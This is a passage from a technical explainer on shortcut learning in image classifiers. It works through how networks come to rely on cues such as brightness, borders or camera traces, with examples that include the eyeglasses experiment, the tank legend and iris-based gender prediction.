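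When features have only two values, the stable feature may never change the pooled classifier's prediction. In one synthetic test, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* uses a stable feature that agrees with the label 75% of the time and an unstable one that agrees 95% of the time in one training source and 70% in the other. If the two sources are equally large, the unstable feature agrees with the label in 82.5% of the pooled examples. Its log-odds are then ±1.55, compared with ±1.10 for the stable feature, so the classifier follows the unstable feature whenever the two disagree. In the test data, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and ordinary pooled training had an accuracy of 9.9%.

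The effect appears in clinical data as well as toy data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that models trained in the ordinary way on data with an extreme, artificially added correlation did worse than chance once the correlation flipped. Milder correlations did less harm.

### Fitting the model to the eyeglasses experiment

In the brightness experiment, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's pooled network misclassified 4% of the matched test set and 37% of the reversed one. We can ask which values of μ and m would produce these two error rates. Since Φ(−1.75) is 4% and Φ(−0.33) is 37%,

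```
√(μ² + m²) = 1.75                    so  μ² + m² ≈ 3.06
(μ² − m²) / √(μ² + m²) = 0.33        so  μ² − m² ≈ 0.58
```

The solution is μ ≈ 1.35 and m ≈ 1.11. Brightness would then be a slightly weaker cue than the glasses, and a classifier that used only the core feature would have an error of Φ(−1.35), or about 9%, on both test sets.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. Two parameters can always be fitted to two error rates, so the good fit is not evidence for the model. The network's internal features may not be normally distributed, and the experimenters drew the size of each brightness change from an exponential distribution. The calculation also assumes that the network found the best possible classifier for its training data.

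The image-quality experiment provides a rough check, because it used the same task, collection of faces and kind of network. Its error rates of 2% and 65% give μ ≈ 1.31 and m ≈ 1.58. The estimated strength of the core feature is about the same as in the brightness experiment, as it should be if the frames were about as easy to see, and a core-only classifier would again have an error of 9% to 10%. The two experiments therefore differ almost entirely in m. Image quality was a stronger cue than the frames, which would explain why the reversed error was above 50% in that experiment but not in the brightness one. Rounding in the published percentages could change either core-only figure by about a percentage point.

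### What Theorem 1 proves about the pooled classifier

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also prove, without assuming normal distributions, that the pooled classifier has an infinite worst-case loss with probability 1 if style features can shift without limit (the first half of their Theorem 1). The second half concerns their conditional variance penalty, which avoids this. The theorem is about logistic regression, a one-layer model whose log-odds are a weighted sum x·θ of the pixel values x.

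The proof assumes that style affects the image additively:

```
X  ←  k_image(X_core) + W · X_style
```

If brightness is the only style feature, W is a single column w, which lists how much each pixel value changes when brightness rises by one unit. The theorem requires the columns of W to be linearly independent, so that no style feature duplicates the effect of others. For brightness alone, this means w is not zero. Style must also vary continuously among pictures with the same label and person, with a positive density around zero. The proof leaves out the penalty on large parameters, though the authors say it extends to penalties that shrink to zero fast enough as the sample grows.

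The logistic loss stays bounded under arbitrary changes in brightness only if the classifier gives brightness no weight, meaning w·θ is exactly zero. Raising a picture's brightness by ξ adds ξ(w·θ) to the log-odds of glasses. If w·θ is positive, brightening pictures of bare faces makes the classifier increasingly confident that they show glasses, and the loss grows roughly in proportion to ξ, without limit. If w·θ is negative, darkening those pictures has the same effect.

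It remains to show that pooled training almost never ends at exactly zero. Let θ* be the classifier with the lowest training loss among those with w·θ = 0. If pooled training also ended with w·θ = 0, it would have ended at θ*. The training loss would then be flat at θ* in every direction, including the direction w. Apart from its sign, the slope of the loss in that direction is

```
(1/n) · Σ r_i (x_i · w)  =  (1/n) · Σ r_i (x_i⁰ · w)  +  (|w|²/n) · Σ r_i b_i
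```

Here b_i is the brightness of picture i, and x_i⁰ is the picture without its style component. The residual r_i is the label, coded as 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability of glasses. Because θ* ignores brightness, neither the residuals nor the x_i⁰ would change if the pictures had other brightness values. With these fixed, the slope is zero only if Σ r_i b_i equals one particular number. Brightness varies continuously and no residual is zero, so this has probability zero. A small step along w or −w therefore lowers the training loss, and θ* cannot be the pooled solution.

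We can also calculate the strength of this pull in the two-feature model. Pictures with glasses have positive residuals and an average brightness of +m, while pictures without glasses have negative residuals and an average brightness of −m. The average of r_i b_i is therefore m times the average size of the residuals. Training makes the classifier use brightness unless brightness is unrelated to the label or the frames leave no residual.

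The theorem does not specify the size of the weight, and it holds even without confounding. If brightness had no relation to glasses, Σ r_i b_i would still differ slightly from the required number by chance, and the worst-case loss would still be infinite. With μ = 1.5 and 20,000 photographs, a typical chance weight on brightness in the log-odds would be about 0.03, compared with about 2 when m = 1. The frames in a typical picture with glasses contribute log-odds of 4.5, so cancelling them would take a brightness shift of about 150 standard deviations at the smaller weight, but only 2.25 at the larger one. Both classifiers have infinite worst-case loss, but only the one with the larger weight would cause trouble in practice.

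Real brightness is also bounded, because a pixel in an ordinary image file has a maximum value. Long before a whole picture reaches that value, the frames can no longer be seen against the white. At that point the additive equation no longer describes the image, and a classifier that uses only the frames fails too. Because the shift in brightness is bounded, the loss is also bounded. The "infinite loss" is best understood to mean that the pooled classifier has no built-in protection against changes in brightness. The error formulas above indicate how much error a realistic change would cause.

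One of the paper's artificial examples shows the problem with a finite sample. It has 20,000 training points in a plane, two classes that a straight line can separate, and a style feature that corresponds to a slanted direction. The pooled classifier's boundary is a nearly horizontal line, which makes almost no mistakes in training. When the test set shifts one class along the style direction, the classifier mislabels every point of that class, for an error of about 51%. A line parallel to the style direction would have separated the classes almost perfectly in both the training and test sets.

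Here the core feature was enough for the classifier to answer correctly without style. But logistic loss also falls as the classifier becomes more confident in answers that are already correct, and using style increased that confidence. How this affects a deep network depends partly on the order in which the network learns its features.

### When using brightness is the right choice

Brightness is still a useful cue if its relation to glasses is the same in the new photographs. A classifier that ignores it then loses accuracy without any benefit. In the example with μ = 1.5 and m = 1, its error is 6.7% instead of 3.6%. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen note that stronger protection against shifts reduces accuracy if the distribution stays the same.

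The training photographs don't show whether the link between brightness and the label will last. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point in a "no free lunch" remark: without assumptions that connect the old distribution to the new one, a predictor can be perfect on everything observed and arbitrary elsewhere. Relying on frames also requires an assumption, that glasses will keep looking like glasses, but it is weaker than assuming that the link with brightness will last.

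How confident one needs to be that future data will match the training data depends on how much using brightness helps on matched data and hurts on reversed data. In the same example, it lowers the error rate by 3.1 percentage points on matched data and raises it by 17.7 on reversed data. If more than about 15% of future photographs come from the reversed distribution and the rest from the matched one, the frames-only classifier makes fewer mistakes overall. Below 15%, using brightness is better on average, but all of the extra errors fall on the reversed photographs. If those photographs come from one hospital or one group of users, the better average may not be enough to justify using brightness.

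Retraining on labelled data from the new source would restore accuracy but would not protect the model if the correlation changed again. In the clinical study, a model trained on the test environment itself scored very well by relying completely on the flipped correlation. According to the study, that model would probably transfer very poorly to other environments.

A more promising response is to keep brightness but relearn how it relates to the label in each new place. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* shows how to do this without new labels. The method applies a classifier based on stable features to the new photographs and uses its predictions as provisional labels. It then measures how brightness relates to these labels, corrects for their known error rates, and adds the resulting brightness term to that classifier's log-odds.

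Suppose a frames-only classifier gives a correct provisional label 80% of the time for both classes. In the reversed collection, 26% of bright pictures show glasses, so the share of bright pictures with the provisional label "glasses" is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.356. The correction formula turns this back into the true share:

```
(0.356 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.156 / 0.6 = 0.26
```

The provisional labels are often wrong, but equally often in bright and dark pictures, so we can subtract their errors. This step works only if the frames and the brightness are independent given the label, and if the frames predict the label as they did in training. The second condition would fail if glasses became much more or less common.

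In the synthetic test where pooled training scored 9.9%, the stable feature alone gave about 75%, and this method reached 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The gains on real images were much smaller. On PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, relearning the unstable features added 2 to 3 percentage points of accuracy in each of the four styles. On a set of medical images, all the methods did about equally well after proper tuning. It is hard to tell from these results how much the method would help with brightness, where the link may be strong but the frames are sometimes too small to give reliable provisional labels.

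*When Shift Happens* (2025) goes further and argues that, when a hidden confounder shifts between environments, the optimal strategy is to learn relations specific to each environment. In its main illustration, an outcome rises with an input within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. Several methods designed to find stable relations also get the direction wrong. Giving the model summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and spread, helps it recover the correct direction, though the paper cautions that these statistics may not contain enough information.

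The brightness of the pictures might not indicate whether the link has reversed, because the invented training collection and its reversed counterpart have the same share of bright pictures. To detect the reversal, a model would need to find out which bright pictures show glasses, which requires recognising glasses without relying on brightness.

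## How gradient training favours brightness over finer detail

Even the best classifier for the training photographs uses brightness and fails more often on reversed data. A trained network can do worse still if it gives brightness more weight than the training data justify. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's brightness experiment found error rates of 4% on matched data and 37% on reversed data, but these rates don't show whether the network gave brightness too much weight.

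In the model with two normally distributed features, an optimal classifier with a core strength μ of 1.35 and a brightness strength m of 1.11 fits those error rates. A classifier with μ = 1.62, m = 0.92 and a weight of 1.2 on brightness, about twice the optimal 0.57, fits them equally well. With the second values of μ and m, an optimal classifier would misclassify 17% of the reversed photographs. The other 20 percentage points of error would come from the way the network learned.

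### Why brightness is easier to read than frames

A network can measure brightness with a single linear unit that adds up all the pixel values with equal weights, regardless of where anything is in the picture. To find spectacle frames, the network needs filters that respond to thin dark lines against lighter skin. Later layers must then combine these lines into two rims and a bridge, and tell them apart from eyebrows and shadows.

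Brightness also changes the input more than frames do. Raising all 9,216 numbers in one of the face photographs by b moves the input a distance of b√9216 = 96b. If frames cover 150 pixels, or 450 numbers at three per pixel, and change each number by b, they move the input only b√450, or about 21b. Early in training, a linear model learns a pattern at a rate proportional to the square of this distance, because the pattern's size affects both the gradient and the resulting change in output. The model would therefore learn brightness about 20 times as fast as frames. If the frames had three times the contrast, the ratio would fall to about 2. This calculation overstates how fast the model learns frames, because it assumes that they cover the same pixels in every photograph.

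*How Do ConvNets Understand Image Intensity?* (2023) studied intensity directly, using artificial greyscale images of a single object among noise. It calls separating dark objects from light ones "trivial", so it used a harder task in which each class covered several separate intensity ranges, such as 0 to 30, 120 to 150 and 210 to 240. A large enough convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, classified 98.2% of test images correctly. A smaller one reached 91.7%, but only 84.5% on images with scrambled pixels, so it also used shape. These results show that such networks can use an object's intensity, but the task had no competing feature like spectacle frames.

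### Predictive strength and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was at most equally predictive. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying its size in the input, then compared each trained network's reliance on the shortcut with the optimal classifier's.

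When the two features were equally predictive, training favoured the more available one, the shortcut. When the shortcut was amplified enough, training favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks relied more on the shortcut. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it.

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour gave evidence about the label. The network favoured the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. They also tested the network on the bird pictures in Waterbirds. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy on birds shown against the background typical of the other class fell much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Accuracy on these birds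 improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) extended the idea of availability to existing image collections. They measured how closely the labels a cue suggests match the patterns a network learns fastest. In Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the shortcut labels were more available than the true ones. In images of digits with a patch in one corner, availability rose as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

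These results suggest that brightness, which affects every pixel, should be highly available. This is an inference, since the experiments varied shapes, patches and backgrounds rather than brightness. One of Lim and colleagues' datasets comes closer, with 95% of the cats in its training set dark and only 5% of the dogs, but the difference is in fur, not lighting. To test the inference, a researcher could measure how well brightness and frames each predict the label, then compare a network's reliance on brightness with the optimal amount.

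### What an early cue leaves for a harder one

Learning brightness first also weakens the training signal for learning the frames. In logistic training, each example affects the weights in proportion to its residual, the gap between the label and the predicted probability. At the start, every prediction is about 0.5, so every residual is about 0.5 in size.

Suppose the network then learns to use brightness alone, and let s again be the share of conflicting pictures (dark with glasses or bright without). The network gives its preferred answer a probability of 1 − s. The residual has size s in agreeing pictures and 1 − s in conflicting ones, so the average size is

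```
(1 − s) · s  +  s · (1 − s)  =  2s(1 − s)
```

If the frames predict the label perfectly, this average is also the strength of the gradient that trains the network to use them. With s = 0.26, as in the invented indoor–outdoor collection, the average is 0.385, or 77% of its starting value. It falls to 19% of that value with s = 0.05 and to 4% with s = 0.01. The conflicting pictures contribute half of the remaining gradient, however rare they are.

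Hermann and colleagues cite *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2021), which analyses a similar situation where training captures some predictive features but not others. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that early in training, a network learns a frequent spurious feature faster than a weaker core feature. The proof uses the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as a linear model with fixed features.

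With squared-error loss, this approximation implies that the error for each independent pattern shrinks exponentially at its own rate. By the time the error for a fast pattern has fallen by 95%, the error for a pattern that the network learns 20 times more slowly has fallen by only 14%. The network still learns the slow pattern eventually, because the patterns don't affect each other. To find out whether an early cue can suppress a harder one, not just be learned before it, we need an analysis in which the network's features change during training.

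### Learning XOR when a simpler cue is present

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a share s of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

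The network trains on fresh batches of examples by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the loss. The main theorem applies when conflicting examples are very rare, with s shrinking faster than 1/log d as d grows, and it also restricts the learning rate, batch size, and the network's width and initial weights. Under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% on agreeing examples and 0% on conflicting ones after roughly log(d)/(learning rate) steps. Without the spurious feature, a network could learn XOR from about the same number of examples.

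The proof divides training into phases. At first, the weights on the spurious feature and on XOR can both grow exponentially, but the spurious weights get ahead because the steady push on the XOR weights is smaller by a factor of √d. The network soon classifies examples whose spurious feature agrees with the label with large margins (the margin is the score in favour of the correct label). Large margins leave small residuals, so the growth rate of the XOR weights is multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the average margin.

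If s stays constant, the suppression can end. The weight on the spurious feature grows in proportion to

```
1 − s − ψ(average margin)
```

where ψ converts a margin into a probability. Growth stops when the network's confidence reaches 1 − s, the true reliability of the cue, and reverses if the network overshoots. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this with d = 100 and ten hidden units. With s = 0.1, the spurious feature dominated and the XOR weights stayed small. With larger shares of conflicting examples, some units picked up XOR around step 500. Others continued to use the spurious feature, so the network had learned both.

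They also derive a growth rate for the XOR weight in a simplified model of one hidden unit, starting once the spurious weight has settled. The rate is 2s(1 − s) · log((1 − s)/s), and its first factor is the same average residual as in the glasses example. The table uses this formula with an initial XOR weight of 0.01. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Share of conflicting examples (s) | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until XOR overtakes the spurious feature |
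|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.40 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 404 |

The trend is more informative than the individual times, because the model ignores interactions between units. The delay becomes long only when conflicting examples are quite rare.

In the face experiment they were probably not that rare, since brightness alone would misclassify 13% or 18% of the matched photographs under the two fits at the start of this section. The network misclassified only 4%, so it must have learned to use the frames as well. This result is closer to the simulations in which the network learned both features than to the theorem. The comparison is loose, however, because the analysis covers two-layer networks and inputs of +1 and −1, while brightness varies continuously.

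### Using brightness even when the frames are certain

When the frames identify the label with certainty, an optimal classifier does not need brightness. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that ordinary training can still produce a model that relies on a shortcut. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number always equalled the label. Another was a shortcut, ten times as large, that agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and 10% of the test examples. The other 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data.

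When many linear rules separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Using only the perfect feature requires a weight of 1, whose square is 1. The shortcut is ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1, whose square is 0.01, is enough for the examples where it agrees with the label.

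The model must still classify the conflicting examples, which it can do by memorising their noise. Suppose there are ten of them, each with 1,000 noise values. The squared noise weights needed to correct all ten add up to about 0.04. Adding the shortcut's squared weight brings the total to 0.05, or a little over 0.1 after allowing for how the noise weights disturb other examples. Both totals are far below the 1 needed to use the perfect feature alone. Similarly, a network could classify most photographs by brightness and memorise the few dark pictures with glasses by details such as the wallpaper.

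Puli and colleagues' theorem requires a small group of conflicting examples, a sufficiently large shortcut and enough noise values. They also observed the effect in neural networks and with a penalty on large weights. As a remedy, they propose losses that discourage very large margins. In their linear task, a model with the same margin on every example must rely only on the perfect feature.

Lim and colleagues qualify this explanation by proving that, in linear networks, the shortcut can still dominate under a strong penalty on large outputs. The preference for large margins is therefore not the only cause. The two results are compatible because they assume different data. In Puli and colleagues' task, the core feature has the same size in every example, so it can give them all the same margin. In Lim and colleagues' data, examples vary around their group's average, so no linear rule can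 give them all the same margin. Real frames also vary in thickness, colour and position.

Variation within each class also helps to explain why Hermann and colleagues find no availability bias in linear networks in their theory. Their proof assumes that this variation is small. Lim and colleagues show that when it is very small, the relative sizes of the groups stop affecting the trained linear network. When it is larger, the network gives more weight to features of the larger groups, such as bright pictures with glasses.

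### Whether weight decay makes a network abandon the shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026) propose in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* that weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, can make a network abandon a shortcut late in training. In their theory, solutions based on shortcuts have larger parameters than solutions based on real features, so the shrinking gradually moves the network from the shortcut to the real features. The time this takes should be inversely proportional to the strength of the decay.

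The theory has a serious inconsistency. It assumes that shortcut solutions have larger parameters, but one of its arguments for why networks reach them first is that their parameters are smaller. The experimental support is also mixed. Truong and Truong added a coloured border to small photographs of ten kinds of object. The border's colour matched the class in 95% of the training images. They measured accuracy on images without borders.

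| Network | Weak decay | Intermediate decay | Strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 58–69% | 55–58% | 26–44% |
| ResNet-18 without normalisation | 60.0% | 69.8% | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalisation | 73.9% | 78.1% | 74.7% |

Intermediate decay was best for both versions of ResNet-18, but not for the smaller network. The predicted relation between decay and delay did not appear either. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every strength of decay. On CelebA, it fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as decay increased. Truong and Truong attribute the Waterbirds and CelebA results to the difficulty of separating shortcuts from real features by parameter size.

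The strength of the correlation had a clearer effect. With the same decay, the smaller network's accuracy without borders was 78.2% when the border matched the class half the time, 58.5% when it matched 95% of the time, and 10.2%, about chance, when it always matched. This agrees with the residual calculation, in which the gradient towards the core feature disappears without conflicting examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar's networks learned XOR without any weight decay when conflicting examples were common enough. An engineer who wants a network to learn frames therefore has better reason to collect dark pictures with glasses than to rely on stronger decay.

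### Differences between architectures

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared three kinds of network on four image collections. They added a 4 × 4 white patch to each training image, in a position that indicated its class, and measured how much accuracy dropped on images without the patch. The drop was largest for vision transformers, which divide an image into pieces and learn how to combine information across them. It was smaller for fully connected networks and smallest for convolutional ones. Higher learning rates increased the drop for all three.

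This ranking may not hold for brightness. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere and often average the results over the image, which makes a patch's position harder to detect. This averaging may have made them less reliant on the patch, but it preserves overall brightness and so could make brightness easier to use.

The effect of normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values during training, may also depend on the cue. In Truong and Truong's border experiment, ResNet-18 reached 78.1% with batch normalisation, which rescales values across many images, and only 50.5% with group normalisation, which rescales them within each image. Both figures come from a single random seed. The order of the two methods could change if the cue were brightness, because rescaling within each image can remove part of the difference between a bright picture and a dark one.

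## Evidence from real photographs, medical images and pretrained models

The brightness, border and patch experiments all used images that researchers had altered on purpose. They show that a network can learn this kind of shortcut, but not how often ordinary photographs contain one.

### The tank story

The best-known example from outside the laboratory is a story about tanks that probably never happened. In a common version, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of a forest. Researchers trained it on half of their photographs, and it classified the other half perfectly, but it did no better than chance on a new set. They then noticed that all the original photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and all those without tanks from a sunny one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The first version of the eyeglasses paper cites this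 story.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects contradictory versions of the tank story going back to 1992. In Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's version, the tanks were photographed in sunshine. They called the story a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he repeated it in a book the same year. In other versions, the tanks were photographed under clouds. Some versions have the network distinguish American tanks from Russian ones, but disagree about which side's tanks were photographed in good weather. In others, the network uses the angle of the shadows, because the army left the range at lunchtime, or the difference between crisp publicity photographs and blurry spy photographs.

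Two versions of the tank story are about brightness. In 1994, Fernando Pereira described a network that had learned only that pictures with tanks differed in average intensity, and asked if anyone knew whether this had really happened. In 2011, Marvin Minsky said someone had developed two rolls of film differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker and the network just measured the total light. Minsky's version would isolate brightness better than any other case here, but he named no source.

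The essay traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s, after a talk about an early tank-detecting network. His suggestion that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones was a guess.

The research behind the talk may have been a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at the company Philco-Ford, which looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither his recollection nor the 1964 paper on the project mentions a failure. A 1962 report by Kanal and others also describes a processing step, the Laplacian, that removes overall brightness. For a pixel with value x and four neighbours a, b, c and d, a simple form of it computes

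```
4x − (a + b + c + d)
```

Adding 20 to every pixel adds 80 through the first term and subtracts 80 through the second, so the result stays the same. A detector that received only this result could not respond to a uniform shift in brightness. It could still respond to a longer exposure, which roughly multiplies every pixel by the same factor and so makes the edges stronger.

The story fits the theory of the pooled classifier, but without a primary source it is not evidence that any network behaved this way.

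The essay also examines a similar story about a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. That network existed, but its makers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice the problem when shown an explanation of its predictions.

### Mascara in images of the iris

The final version of Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's paper opens instead with a documented case, in which mascara in iris images helped programs predict gender. *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?* (Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer, 2017) used 3,000 near-infrared images of 750 men and 750 women. Just over 60% of the women's images showed mascara or eyeliner, and none of the men's did.

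Images of women with cosmetics had lower average brightness than images of men, while images of women without cosmetics had almost the same distribution of average brightness as those of men. A brightness threshold separated men from women with cosmetics with an error rate of about 37%. A similar threshold for separating men from women without cosmetics had an error rate of about 50%.

The first threshold misclassifies 37% of the men and 37% of the women with cosmetics. Women without cosmetics have the same range of brightness as men, so it labels about 63% of them as men. If 60% of the women wear cosmetics, the error rate among women is 0.6 × 0.37 + 0.4 × 0.63, or 47%. With equal numbers of men and women, we estimate that the threshold would be about 58% accurate on the whole collection.

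A neural network given the iris's pixel values reached about 60% accuracy. Kuehlkamp and colleagues suggest that it may have learned average intensity, or something no more powerful. The similar accuracy makes this plausible but does not prove it, because two classifiers can both reach 60% by getting different images right. A more direct test would be to darken the men's images by as much as mascara darkens the women's and count how many predictions change.

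Mascara also provided a cue other than brightness. Before classification, software masks the parts of the iris that eyelids and eyelashes cover. Thicker, darker lashes are easier for the software to detect, so mascara can enlarge the masked area. Kuehlkamp and colleagues trained a network on the outline of the mask alone, and it was about as accurate as the networks given the iris pixels. Although the study measured brightness, it therefore did not separate the effect of brightness from that of the mask's shape.

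Earlier work reached accuracies as high as 97%, partly because of cosmetics and partly because several studies had images of the same people in the training and test sets, so a classifier could do well by recognising individuals. In Kuehlkamp and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy was 77% on a collection that allowed this overlap and 61% on one that did not.

Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Predicting Gender From Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, tested gender prediction on 6,240 images of 2,005 people. They trained classifiers on the men plus either all the women, only the women with cosmetics, or only the women without. The test set always included men and both groups of women. With simple measurements of the iris as input, removing the women without cosmetics from training lowered accuracy slightly. Removing the women with cosmetics lowered it much more, although both changes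 made the training set smaller. The classifiers had evidently relied partly on cosmetics to predict gender.

Brightness alone was a weak cue in this larger collection. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer tested 18 simple measurements one at a time, including the average intensity of the whole iris and of five bands within it. None predicted gender more than 7 percentage points better than chance. A network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 63% accurate on the iris alone and 81% accurate when the image included the area around the eye. Most of the information about gender was therefore outside the iris, where eyelashes and make-up are easiest to see.

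### Dark pictures and downward gaze

In the iris images, the label affects the picture through make-up. Gaze estimation, where a model uses a photograph of a face to judge which way the person is looking, is closer to the outdoor–indoor example. In *De-confounded Gaze Estimation*, Liang, Bao and Lu imagine a dataset with many pictures of people using their phones at night. The pictures are dark, and the people are looking down at their screens. A model trained on this dataset would tend to predict a downward gaze for dark pictures, including those of a driver looking at the road.

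The kind of association illustrated by the hypothetical phone dataset also occurs in ETH-XGaze, a real collection. Liang and colleagues plot its gaze directions and show that their distribution under a given illumination differs from their overall distribution. Their training method separates features related to gaze from unrelated ones and replaces the unrelated ones with their average. It improved accuracy on new collections by up to 36.2% over their baseline. The unrelated features include the person's identity and complexion as well as the lighting, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the original error came from brightness.

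### Exposure and diagnosis in medical scans

A shared setting can also link a diagnosis to the brightness of a scan. In an invented example, a hospital X-rays patients on its wards with a portable machine and other patients with a fixed machine in its clinic. Pneumonia affects 40% of the ward patients and 10% of the clinic patients. The portable machine produces pale images 90% of the time and the fixed one 20% of the time. If each machine supplies half of the images, the probability of pneumonia is

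```
pale image:  (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.35
dark image:  (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.13
```

Within either machine's images, paleness gives no information about pneumonia.

The confounder is often easier to find in medical images than in ordinary photographs, because medical image files usually record the machine and its settings. A researcher can test a model on each machine's images separately. If the model ranks patients well across the whole hospital but poorly among those imaged on the same machine, it has probably learned where the hospital took the image rather than what pneumonia looks like.

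The clinical study described earlier does not show how often exposure correlates with diagnosis in practice, because its researchers introduced the extreme correlation themselves. It also does not isolate the effect of image brightness.

### Traces of the camera in pretrained models

Many engineers now start with a pretrained encoder instead of training a network from scratch. A pretrained encoder is a network that has already learned, from a very large collection of images, to turn an image into a list of numbers describing it. Even though those images are varied, the encoder may still rely on shortcuts based on lighting or camera settings.

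Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether the outputs of 47 encoders reveal how a photograph was taken. They covered the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects, then trained a linear classifier to predict camera settings from each encoder's output. The classifier still predicted settings such as exposure time and aperture well above chance. Its accuracy at identifying the camera's manufacturer, where chance was 11%, exceeded 20% for every encoder trained to match images with captions and 30% for some of them.

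A classifier can predict exposure time without measuring brightness. In Ramos and colleagues' data, exposure times ranged from 1/1,000 to 1/30 of a second, a factor of 33. But an automatic camera uses short exposures in strong light and long ones in weak light, so both pictures come out about equally bright. The classifier may have inferred the exposure from noise or motion blur instead.

Ramos and colleagues next changed how image processing was related to content. They classified each test image by finding the most similar images in a labelled collection and using their labels. In one arrangement, images of the correct class had the same JPEG compression as the test image and all other images had a different one. In the other, the wrong classes shared the test image's compression instead. Accuracy differed considerably between the two arrangements for some encoders, although compression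 should not matter for recognising an object. Sharpening and resizing had smaller effects, and the interpolation method mostly had little effect.

Ramos and colleagues also gave every labelled image the same compression, different from that of the test image, or assigned compression at random. In both cases, accuracy fell only slightly for most encoders. The drop in the reverse arrangement therefore came mainly from the association between compression and class, not from unfamiliar compression. They acknowledge that the reverse arrangement is extreme, since it required a separate labelled collection for each test image.

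A similar effect appeared with real cameras in an experiment on 730 objects and scenes. Each was photographed twice from the same angle and under the same conditions, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. The encoder had to find the second photograph of a scene among photographs of other scenes. When those other photographs came from the same type of camera as the first photograph, some encoders that had been nearly perfect found the right match less than 85% of the time. The two cameras may have rendered the same scene with different brightness, but they also differed in sharpness, noise and colour, and the experiment did not separate these differences.

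Encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, were the most sensitive to these traces, and self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, were the least sensitive. Ramos and colleagues suspected that this was because self-supervised training makes strong random changes to the colour and shape of images. They trained a CLIP-style model with and without random changes to colour and sharpness, and the changes greatly reduced the effect of image processing on classification. Such changes cannot fully explain the difference, because SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, retained less information about JPEG compression even though it was trained without them.

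### Why the encoders learn camera settings

If certain subjects usually come with certain camera settings, an encoder can use the settings to predict the subject. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for such links in the collections that encoders learn from. They measured these links with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two categories are unrelated and 1 when they are as closely associated as possible. For two yes-or-no variables, V equals the absolute value of their correlation. In the invented collection of pictures, glasses and brightness have a covariance of 0.12 and each has a variance of 0.25, so V is 0.12/0.25 = 0.48.

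The natural links in ImageNet were much weaker. V between JPEG settings and object class was 0.047 in the version with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in the larger version with about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to camera and processing traces. This fits the explanation, but the two versions also differ in size and number of classes.

About 40 million images in LAION, a collection of images and captions from the web, include a record of camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found that birds and kitchens had clearly different exposure times. The reason is probably similar to the one in the glasses example, since people photograph birds outdoors in daylight and kitchens indoors. Bird photographers also choose short exposures to freeze movement, so the subject influences the camera setting directly.

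#### Training with a controlled link

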